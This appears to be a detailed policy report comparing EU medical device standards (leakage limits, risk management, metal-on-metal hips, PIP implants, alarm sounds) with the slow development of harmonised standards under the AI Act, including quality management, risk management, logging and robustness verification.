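IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, contains many performance requirements, including limits on leakage current, the small current that escapes from a device and can flow through the patient. A part that connects directly to the heart may pass at most 10 microamperes into the patient in normal use, and 50 after a single fault, such as a broken earth wire. The limits for other parts are ten times higher. To simulate a fault, a tester disconnects the earth wire and reads the current from a meter.

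Three other widely used standards consist mainly of process requirements:

| Standard | Subject | What the maker must do | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Identify hazards, estimate risks, reduce them and check the result | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO 13485 | Quality systems | Control suppliers, production, inspections, records and complaints | How good the product must be |
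| IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | Plan, document, test and maintain software, with more work where a fault could cause more harm | How often the software may fail |

Makers still need numbers to follow a process standard, so they choose them. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how this works for the inspection of high-risk devices such as pacemakers. ISO 13485 requires the maker to validate an automated inspection, but the usual way to calculate the number of trials comes from statistics:

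n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here n is the number of trials that the inspection must pass without missing a defect, R is the share of defects it should catch, and C is how confident the maker wants to be that it does. Typical values for a high-risk inspection are 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which give 298.1, rounded up to 299 trials. If the maker accepted 90% reliability at the same confidence, 29 trials would be enough. An auditor could challenge that choice only by disputing the maker's reasons, because ISO 13485 doesn't set a figure.

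### Where the numbers have worked

The limits on leakage current do well on the four questions. They leave little to interpretation, two laboratories should get similar readings, and the test measures the same kind of current that can disturb a patient's heart. A manufacturer whose device exceeds the limit will find it hard to persuade a notified body that the device is safe.

The case for these limits rests more on physiology than on accident statistics. A current too weak to feel through the skin can stop the heart if a catheter carries it there, so keeping the current below a measured limit removes a known cause of death. The number of deaths the standard has prevented is much harder to estimate, because hospitals also improved their wiring and began to test equipment regularly.

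Even IEC 60601-1 leaves some decisions to designers' own risk management. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) recommended that the standard's drafters do this sparingly, because the standard's main purpose is to supply up-to-date requirements and solutions.

Sterilisation shows how process requirements can help makers meet a fixed target. EN 556-1 allows a device to be labelled "sterile" only if the chance of a living microbe on it is at most one in a million. Makers can't check this by testing finished devices, because they would need to test millions of them. Instead, the maker measures how quickly the treatment kills microbes and calculates how long to run it. Suppose a device starts with 1,000 microbes and each minute of treatment kills 90% of those left. After three minutes one microbe remains on average,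 and after nine minutes the chance of a survivor is one in a million.

Companion standards for sterilisation by gas, steam and radiation set out how a maker should develop and check the treatment. These are process requirements, but the maker can't choose an easier target, and an outsider can repeat the measurements. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021), which lists the standards cited under the Medical Device Regulation, includes EN 556-1 and several of these companions.

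### EN ISO 14971: seven differences from the law

ISO 14971 has no equivalent of the one-in-a-million target. Its 2007 edition "does not specify acceptable risk" and leaves that decision to the manufacturer. ISO's members confirmed the text by a broad majority in October 2010. A month later, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, the European Commission formally objected to the European version and several other medical standards.

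CEN did not rewrite the clauses. It republished them unchanged in 2012, with new annexes explaining where they fell short of the directives. CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012) lists seven "content deviations" from the main medical device directive:

| Subject | ISO 14971 | The directive, as the annex reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The maker may disregard them | The maker must reduce every risk and weigh it against the benefit |
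| Acceptable risk | The maker appears free to set the threshold | No threshold may replace that reduction and weighing |
| Cost | Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so cost can count | Risks must be reduced "as far as possible", whatever the cost |
| Risk-benefit analysis | Optional in some cases | Always required |
| Protective measures | The maker may stop once the risk is acceptable | The maker must use every type of measure that improves safety |
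| Safe design | The term has no definition | Design and construction must remove or reduce risks as far as possible |
| Warnings | They can count as reducing risk | The maker may not count them |

The third difference caused the most obvious difficulty. Suppose a maker could slightly reduce the risk of a pump failing by adding a part that doubled the pump's price. Under the standard, the maker could decide that the improvement wasn't worth the cost, but under the annex it could not use cost as a reason to leave the part out.

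The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group objected in a paper that this gave makers no point at which to stop and could make devices unaffordable for some patients. It also quoted the directive's preamble, which tells readers to take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. The legal argument is good, and the worry about patients is reasonable. But 12 of the 18 people in the working group came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the paper gave makers back much of the discretion the annex had taken away. For example, it allowed them to treat a risk as acceptable if death or serious harm was unlikely, and to count safety instructions as risk control. The paper was only guidance, and the Commission did not accept it.

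The 2017 Regulation settled part of the argument by defining reducing a risk "as far as possible" as reducing it without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a maker need not add a safety feature that would spoil the treatment. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but still specifies no levels, according to the Slovenian standards body's catalogue entry (SIST, 2020). The Commission cited that edition, with a European amendment, in May 2022.

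Annex Z exposed this fault in the standard, as it was meant to. But it could not make the standard a test of safety, because nobody had agreed how much risk was too much. The authorities still recommended using the standard. The 2012 annex records their experience that it led manufacturers to comply better with the law, but gives no figures.

### Metal-on-metal hips: a test with a well-placed implant

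An artificial hip has a ball on top of the thigh bone and a cup in the pelvis. In the 2000s many surgeons used large metal balls in metal cups, hoping the joint would move further and dislocate less often. The surfaces rubbed and released metal particles into the surrounding tissue, which caused problems for patients.

Before sale, makers tested wear in a simulator that moves the ball inside the cup under load for millions of simulated steps. The standard test, ISO 14242-1, assumes normal walking with both parts in their intended positions, which surgeons don't always achieve. If the cup is too steep, or its centre is out of line with the ball's, the ball can press on the cup's rim, a fault called edge loading.

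Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro*, compared two designs under standard and adverse conditions. One was a 36 mm total hip replacement with a fully hemispherical cup. The other was a 39 mm surface replacement, which caps the ball of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, and has a shallower cup. The table gives the metal worn away, in cubic millimetres per million steps:

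| Position of the parts | 36 mm total replacement | 39 mm surface replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as in the standard test | 0.35 | Below 0.2, judging by the ratios reported |
| Cup too steep | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| Centres out of line by 0.5 mm | About 4.7 | 9.5 |

A surgeon could place the cup at a good angle and still leave a misalignment of half a millimetre, the more harmful fault, because an ordinary X-ray does not show it. The steep cup also affected only one of the two designs, so a single extra test might have reassured the maker of the other. The experiment used as few as three implants of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an increase of more than 50 times is too large to be explained by chance differences between samples.

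National registries, which record how long implants last, measured the harm to patients. DePuy recalled its ASR metal hips in August 2010 after the National Joint Registry of England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about one in eight within five years. About 90% of hip replacements in general last 15 years, according to *Effects of Physiological Loading from Patient-Derived Activities of Daily Living*.

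In 2003, Fisher and colleagues at Leeds began including misaligned centres in their own tests of new materials. Clinical reports in 2004 linked steep cups to higher metal levels, and reports in 2008 linked them to heavy wear. The international standard for testing edge loading, ISO 14242-4, appeared in May 2018, about 15 years after the Leeds tests began and nearly eight years after the ASR recall.

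The new test in ISO (2018) tilts the cup to 55 degrees and runs the simulator in two ways, once with the centres aligned and once with a mismatch of 4 mm. In the second set-up, a spring pushes the cup sideways whenever the load drops, so the next step forces the ball back over the rim. The laboratory must test at least three implants for three million cycles and inspect them for cracks and other damage.

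ISO 14242-4 sets a demanding test but no maximum wear rate. The laboratory compares the new implant with at least three examples of a similar one that has performed well in patients. This sensibly gives the laboratory result some clinical meaning, but the standard doesn't state how much worse the new implant may be, and two companies could choose different reference implants.

The test standard was at fault for treating an ideal operation as typical. The approval system was also at fault if it accepted a good simulator result in place of enough evidence from patients. *Effects of Physiological Loading from Patient-Derived Activities of Daily Living* notes that ISO 14242-1 still uses smooth, regular movements that leave out pauses and variations in walking speed and the direction of force. Even a better simulator could not reproduce every patient, so registries would still be needed because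 they can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate.

### PIP: fraud behind a certified quality system

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone gel, but it secretly filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

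The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's design file and quality system. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. PIP could hide the industrial gel before each visit and show the auditors documents for the approved gel.

A quality standard such as ISO 13485 already requires a maker to control its materials and keep truthful records. PIP broke those rules and would have broken a stricter one too. A better product test would not have helped much either if PIP had chosen the samples, since it could have supplied implants with the right gel. An auditor had a better chance of catching the fraud by arriving unannounced, taking implants from the warehouse, or comparing how much medical gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold.

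A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15). The Court ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left the question of whether the notified body owed patients compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

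The weakness was mainly in the auditing rules. The 2017 Regulation now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples. This is a better response to PIP than a longer quality standard, although a company that changes its material just after an audit might not face another unannounced one for up to five years.

A standard for the implants themselves can still give honest makers a common set of tests, and give an inspector who has taken a genuine sample something to measure it against. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) first cited EN ISO 14607, the standard on breast implants, under the Regulation in June 2026.

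### Alarm sounds that nurses could not tell apart

IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical equipment. Its 2006 edition assigned short melodies to different kinds of problem, such as trouble with the heart, breathing or drug delivery. A more urgent alarm had more notes. This was a design requirement, and a technician with a microphone could check that a device played the right tune.

*Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* recounts that early editions drew on research into keeping alarms audible over competing sounds. But people who hear an alarm's melody may not know what it means. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a 2020 review, reports that fewer than 30% of undergraduates could identify the alarms in a globally recognised set after training. Other studies found recognition rates of 39% among nurses and 33% among anaesthetists. In a study of a standardised set, only two of 14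 nurses identified every alarm, and the nurses did worse when alarms overlapped.

According to the review, this confusion arises because the melodies are too similar. Hospitals have separate problems with noise and with staff who stop reacting after hearing too many alarms. A 2017 survey cited in *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* found that the alarm had sounded in about 40% of alarm-related incidents and near misses, but this figure doesn't show how many of those cases were due to the melodies.

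A 2020 amendment added "auditory icons", sounds that suggest the problem, such as a heartbeat for a heart alarm. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) compared three icons with three sounds based on the older alarms. Volunteers monitored simulated patients through three four-minute scenarios while doing another task that needed attention. Heart, oxygen and technical problems set off the alarms several times.

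The volunteers responded more accurately to the icons. The type of sound accounted for roughly a third of the variation in accuracy, a large effect. Still, three alarms in a laboratory are much easier to tell apart than the many sounds of an intensive care ward. Edworthy also helped develop the new sounds, so tests by other researchers in working hospitals would be valuable.

The old melodies would easily have passed the first two of the four questions. They failed the third because a device could play the right notes without the nurse knowing what to do. The drafters could have discovered this with little effort by asking nurses to learn the melodies before the standard fixed them. Since the revised standard recommends the icons and hospitals keep equipment for years, staff may have to recognise both sets of sounds for some time.

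### Five years without the main electrical standard

When the Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, the Commission had not cited a single harmonised standard under it. The first five followed in July. The list has grown slowly since then, as the citation dates in a list published by the European Commission (2026) show:

| Date | Standards added | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
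| July 2021 | 5 | 5 | Sterilisation, skin irritation tests |
| January 2022 | 9 | 14 | ISO 13485, quality systems |
| May 2022 | 2 | 16 | ISO 14971, risk management |
| July 2023 | 1 | 17 | Tests for skin allergy |
| March 2024 | 8 | 25 | Packaging for sterile devices |
| October 2024 | 1 | 26 | Sterile processing |
| April 2025 | 6 | 32 | Gloves, ambulance stretchers |
| October 2025 | 4 | 36 | Face masks, surgical gowns |
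| January 2026 | 12 | 48 | Hip and knee implants |
| April 2026 | 3 | 51 | Hearing aids |
| June 2026 | 14 | 65 | IEC 60601-1, breast implants |

The June 2026 total of 65 standards was about 23% of the 277 the Commission had requested for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) gives the same total. A draft decision from July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would add seven more, including one for condoms. Neither IEC 62304, on software, nor IEC 60601-1-8, on alarms, was on the June list or in the draft.

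The original deadline for all the standards was 27 May 2024, according to AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines*. The European Commission has since moved it to 27 May 2028. The Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024) blamed the Commission's own long procedures and a lack of experts in the technical committees. It acknowledged that the shortage of harmonised standards was one of the most significant problems in applying the Regulation.

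ISO and IEC's court case over free access to their texts made the delay worse. Casus Consulting (2026), a regulatory consultancy, reports that the Commission cited no medical standards based on ISO or IEC texts between October 2024 and January 2026. All ten medical standards it cited in that period were purely European, which is why standards for stretchers and face masks were cited before those for hip implants. An interim agreement allowed citations to resume while the case continued. The agreement also makes the case less likely to delay JTC 21's logging standard.

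Makers still had some technical rules to follow. Many older devices could stay on sale under their old certificates, and the EU extended that transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. For new certificates, the Regulation requires makers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a recent international standard is good evidence of that even without a citation. In 2014, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group had similarly recommended using harmonised standards where they exist, then other recognised standards, then clinical experience and the maker's own reasoning.

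So a company could still test a heart monitor against the leakage limits in IEC 60601-1, and a notified body could still accept the results. But the company lacked the presumption of conformity, and the notified body could ask for more evidence or prefer a different edition of the standard. This was slower and less certain, but it worked because engineers had agreed on the limits and the tests decades earlier. Makers of breast implants could not yet use a common specification, because one was still being prepared in early 2026. Casus Consulting reports that work on it had resumed, according to the minutes of a meeting that February.

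## Which AI Act standards exist so far, and what do they require?

By December 2026, providers of high-risk AI had one cited standard, EN 18286 on quality management, and a set of drafts. Unlike makers of medical devices, they have no long-agreed limits to test against while they wait for other standards to be cited.

### The two requests

The European Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so the request followed the Commission's proposal. In the replacement request, M/613, dated 23 June 2025, the Commission explained that the standards now had to match the final Act and that CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. M/613 set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. The standards bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European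 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service maintains. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027.

M/613 gives the drafters a lot of freedom. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but its annex also allows process-based specifications and calls for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". The standards must require providers to select, declare and measure their own accuracy metrics and levels. They must set out ways to measure accuracy against defined levels only for certain kinds of system, "where justified".

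If a draft lets the provider choose the number, JTC 21 is therefore partly doing what the Commission asked. But the Commission's checklist also requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard can satisfy both only if it limits how the provider chooses the number.

The request contains even less detail on robustness and human oversight. For each, it asks the drafters to cover everything in the relevant article of the Act. A general passage indicates that there will be specific oversight requirements for particular sectors or uses, but the section on oversight contains none.

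### What stage has each standard reached?

Both requests cover the same ten areas. The table is based mainly on *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, and on later catalogue entries. "In development" means that the standard had no citation when the European Parliament updated its timeline on 21 October 2026 and the catalogues list no more precise stage.

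| Area | Article of the Act | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Data and data governance | 10 | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | 2026 draft, German edition dated January 2027 |
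| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18229-4, prEN 18281 (computer vision) | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Probably a further part of prEN 18229 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Catalogues differ on how prEN 18229, the "trustworthiness framework", is divided. It used to have two parts, which an older sheet, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act*, lists as "logging, transparency and human oversight" and "accuracy and robustness". The July 2026 sheet gives logging, transparency and human oversight a part each. Part 4 covers accuracy, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. DIN's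 *AI trustworthiness framework* mixes the two schemes in its entry for Part 2, which has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" but a summary that describes transparency.

The newer division is more reliable, because the enquiry draft of Part 1 covers only logging. None of these catalogues lists a new part for robustness, but an earlier call for experts, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, placed robustness within the framework, so it seems most likely to go in a fifth part.

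### EN 18286: rules for the company

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs the organisation that builds an AI system. iTeh Standards reproduces the contents list and opening pages of the October 2025 enquiry draft, but the final text may differ in some details.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft, the company first identifies the legal requirements that apply and plans how to meet them. Its managers adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and make sure staff have the right skills. The company then divides the software's life cycle into stages, with procedures for design, testing and data management. After release, it monitors the software, controls changes and suppliers, reports serious incidents and corrects failures. Managers periodically review whether these measures work.

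The draft's introduction uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, so the company needs to know what those requirements mean for its software. One annex explains how to select technical specifications and how EN 18286 fits with the other harmonised standards. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so the company must work out for itself how robust its software should be.

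Annex ZA of EN 18286, which links the standard's clauses to the law, mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management. Under M/613, such an annex must identify any relevant requirements that the standard does not cover, and it cannot list a clause that merely refers to another standard as covering that standard's subject. EN 18286 can therefore require a provider to have a risk management process without giving any presumption that the process satisfies Article 9. Robustness and human oversight are also left to other standards. Technical documentation is a partial exception, because under M/613 the drafters were to deal with it mainly in the quality management standard rather than in a separate one.

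EN 18286, the first cited AI standard, sets no measurable requirements for how an AI system must behave. It regulates the maker because Article 17 does too. Two companies could follow the standard equally well, and both might test every release, keep the results and investigate complaints, while one company's product wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and the other's rejects 20%. An authority could argue that the second product is not accurate enough, but it would have to base the argument on Article 15, because EN 18286 sets no error rate.

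The standard is still useful. AI systems often change after release, and a record of each change helps investigators find out which version caused a problem. An auditor can also check fairly easily whether the company has a procedure for reporting incidents and has followed it. But the PIP scandal showed that a certified quality system reveals little about the product if nobody tests the product itself.

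EN 18286 also does not let providers of biometric systems avoid a notified body. That exemption depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, while EN 18286 covers the quality management requirement in Article 17. Small providers may have less need of the standard, because the 2026 amendments to the Act extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

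### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 because the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system.

ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. M/613, like the Act, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the Act's definition, a bank's extra profit from AI loan scoring does not affect the size of the risk of unfair refusals. The standards also differ in purpose, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI according to its own objectives, while EN 18286 is meant to help it comply with the law.

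Adam Leon Smith's commentary on the enquiry draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adds a third difference. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, but a harmonised standard must not leave that kind of arbitrary choice to the provider. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of their work, because an annex maps the draft's clauses to that standard's.

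The Commission's decision was sound, since a provider could have followed ISO/IEC 42001 carefully while pursuing goals other than the Act's. The change corrected the quality system's purpose but added no limits on the product.

### prEN 18228: the provider sets the acceptable risk

The draft standard on risk management does not set such a limit. According to its scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and providers must instead establish their own "objective criteria".

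The draft adds a more detailed method than a general quality system contains. A provider describes what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. If a risk exceeds the provider's criteria, the provider must reduce it, choosing among types of control in a set order of preference, and check that the measures work. It then judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the whole system. Separate clauses cover test plans, testing in real-world conditions and collecting information after release.

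Harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury. The provider of the recruitment software would have to consider how often the software might discriminate against women, how serious that would be, and what rate to accept. An outsider could check whether the provider had set a rate, had evidence for it and had kept to it. But the outsider could not use the standard to judge whether the rate was too lenient, because the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

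The draft standard prEN 18228 closely resembles ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and borrows at least one definition from it. The Commission cited the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 even though that edition sets no levels of acceptable risk, so the lack of such levels in prEN 18228 is unlikely to stop the Commission from citing it.

### Logging: a requirement on the system itself

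The draft on logging shows that AI standards can set requirements for the system itself as well as duties for the company. Clause 5.2.1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) requires that an AI system "be designed and implemented with the technical capability to automatically record events". An inspector can run the system and see whether it produces a log.

The clauses on remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people in a crowd from their faces, are more specific. They cover records of when the system was used, the database it searched, the input data, and the people who reviewed the results. These clauses were easier to draft than those on robustness because Article 12 of the Act already lists the records, so the committee only had to work out how systems should keep them.

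For other events, the provider decides how much of the system's functioning must be traceable, given the system's purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. A table attaches further requirements to certain hazards. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed to a cause. This rule limits the provider's discretion without imposing the same retention period on every system, and drafters could use the same approach for other requirements.

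### The February 2025 review

The Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, about seven months after the Act's text was final. The main problems it reported were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the interplay between the standards, and their structure and scope. It didn't tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which problems, or whether they had too much detail or too little. Too little seems more likely, because the Commission's checklist calls for clear requirements and reproducible tests.

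Interplay between the standards was still a problem in May 2026. The risk management and logging drafts each list the other as a document whose content forms part of their own requirements. A provider therefore can't fully apply either until both are final, and a change to one may affect the other. The risk management draft also uses the logging draft's old title, from before JTC 21 divided up the framework. M/613 directs the drafters to avoid chains of references from one standard to another, but also to make the standards form a single system, so some links are unavoidable.

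JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. It may help readers find their way around the standards, but it can't fix a circular reference.

### Delays and new dates

EN 18286 took nearly 41 months from the first request to citation. JTC 21 took almost a year and a half to get an approved project, partly because the Act was unfinished and experts were arguing over ISO/IEC 42001. Drafting took about another year, and going from enquiry to citation took just under a year more.

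This was fast for a harmonised standard. According to the Commission's 2024 figures, the average time from the adoption of a request to citation is about 4.4 years. The original deadline of less than two years was therefore unrealistic, especially for a new committee working on a law that was not yet final.

Other standards are further behind. The logging draft went to enquiry more than 15 months after the deadline of 12 February 2025 given in CEN's catalogue entry. The entry also gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, three months after M/613 expires, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request.

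JTC 21 has tried to speed up. At its Copenhagen plenary it received a new calendar that strictly limits the time for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Time limits can stop long arguments over wording, but they also favour people who are happy with the existing draft, who only have to wait for time to run out. The Commission said in February 2026 that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay, but guidance gives no presumption of conformity.

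Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, for Annex III uses and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, so finished standards alone would not have removed the case for a delay.

The postponement has a lasting effect because of a rule on older systems. A provider that lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers of recruitment software now have 16 more months to qualify for this exemption, so people who apply for jobs in 2029 could still face software that never had to meet the Act's requirements on robustness or human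 oversight.

The new dates may not leave enough time either. If the logging standard is published on schedule and citation then takes the recent average of more than 300 days, the presumption of conformity will begin in spring 2028, after the Annex III requirements apply. If the Commission acts as quickly as it did on EN 18286, the presumption could begin a few months before those requirements apply.

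### Can standards keep up with AI?

AI models became much more capable while JTC 21 worked on EN 18286. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This was about an hour in March 2025, nearly two years after the first request. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly ninefold between the opening of the EN 18286 enquiry and the standard's citation.

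This comparison exaggerates the problem for some products. METR tests the most capable general models, largely on software tasks, while a bank's credit-scoring system may change little from year to year. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and points their developers to a code of practice instead. But Annex III classifies systems by how people use them. A recruiter could replace a program that ranks CVs with an agent that finds and interviews candidates and rejects most of them. A test designed for the ranking program would miss much of what the agent does.

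A good reply is that process rules age more slowly than numerical limits. A duty to control changes and investigate incidents makes as much sense for the agent as for the ranking program. The risk management draft also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the expected precautions can improve without a new edition of the standard. If JTC 21 had set a maximum error rate in 2023, it might now be far too easy to meet, or apply to a test that nobody considers useful.

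This is a strong argument for standardising quality management first, but a weaker one for leaving out numerical requirements altogether. Process rules last partly because they require so little of the product. Some numerical requirements also last. For example, the required distance between a light curtain and a press depends on how fast a person's hand moves, which has not changed since engineers first measured it.

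A required score on a fixed set of test images could become outdated within months. A limit on how often recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified applicants would last longer, because it is defined by the harm to the applicant and applies to any technology that makes the decision. The committee would still have to update the method for measuring those errors, and each new edition of the standard would need its own citation before it gave a presumption of conformity.

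## Can a standard say how robust an AI system must be?

Any numerical limit on robustness would have to fit Article 15 of the AI Act, which Spain's AI supervision agency reproduces in a guide for providers (AESIA, 2025). Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Article 15(4) requires it to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

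A provider held to "appropriate" can stop once its system is good enough for its purpose, but one held to "as resilient as possible" must continue for as long as it can find improvements, much like the medical device makers who had to reduce risks "as far as possible". A pass mark would fit the first phrase well but the second less well, because a provider whose system only just passed could often have done more.

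A provider may achieve resilience through redundancy, such as a backup system, or through a fail-safe plan that stops the system when something goes wrong. Article 15 contains no numbers, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The Commission's first standardisation request, M/593, was more demanding than this wording suggests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as calling for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. If drafters could not cover every purpose, they were to supply at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing between them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a few requirements that covered all sectors but were clear enough to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

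### What the public can see of the robustness draft

In February 2026 JTC 21 had a single draft covering accuracy and robustness. ETUC reported that on 28 and 30 January the working group had reviewed the last requests to reconsider the text, and that it was about to send the draft to the Commission before the enquiry. JTC 21 then split the draft. DIN lists robustness as Part 5 of the trustworthiness framework, a project that began on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the requirements apply to Annex III systems. The Commission's reviewers may have been dissatisfied with the joint draft, or the committee may have wanted shorter documents that could progress separately.

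The drafts are confidential, so outsiders can see little more than titles and scopes. The joint draft was to provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". The new part on accuracy has the same aim and is not specific to any sector, according to its CEN abstract. If Part 5 follows this pattern, the same clauses will have to cover exam marking, border control and road tunnels, and no single error rate would suit all three. The committee has also been short of specialists. In an appeal carried by StandICT.eu, the drafters were "urgently looking for" experts in accuracy and robustness.

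International standards give a better idea of what the drafters could write. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so a usable requirement has to name the circumstances in which the system must maintain its performance.

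### What a formal proof can establish

Part 2 of the series covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of testing examples of it. A common property is local robustness. If x is an input, such as a photograph, and f(x) is the label that the system gives it, the requirement is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x′ is an altered version of the input, ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the requirement covers. For photographs, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel.

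Ordinary testing can't establish this. A tiny greyscale image, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can become up to eight shades lighter or darker, it can take 17 values, so the number of possible altered images has 965 digits. The introduction to Part 2, on BSI's website, describes testing every input as intractable.

A formal method checks the whole range at once. Suppose a simple system approves a loan if 2a − b is above zero, where a is a score for income and b a score for debt. An applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 gets 0.7 and is approved. If each score could be wrong by up to ε = 0.1, the worst case is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is still above zero, which proves that no error within the range changes the decision. If ε were 0.3, the worst case would be 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the decision could change.

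For a neural network, one approach is to carry such ranges through layer by layer. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to prove a property that the network has. When it succeeds, the result is certain, which it could not be from testing any number of images.

AESIA notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples, so a provider that verifies 1,000 photographs cannot be certain about the next one. The provider also cannot require that tiny changes never alter the label of any input. A long chain of tiny changes can turn a picture of an empty road into a picture of a blocked one, so both pictures would get the same label and the system would be useless. A clause would therefore have to exclude borderline cases, and somebody would have to decide which cases those are.

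A more serious problem is that ε is a poor measure of real disturbances. If a camera shifts by one pixel, a pixel on the edge of a white van in front of a dark wall may jump from nearly white to nearly black. That far exceeds a limit of eight shades, though a person would barely notice the shift. Fog, glare and a dirty lens also change many pixels by large amounts. The proof also covers countless patterns of faint speckle that no camera would produce. In addition, the formula compares the system's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the truth, so a system that always reports an empty road satisfies it.

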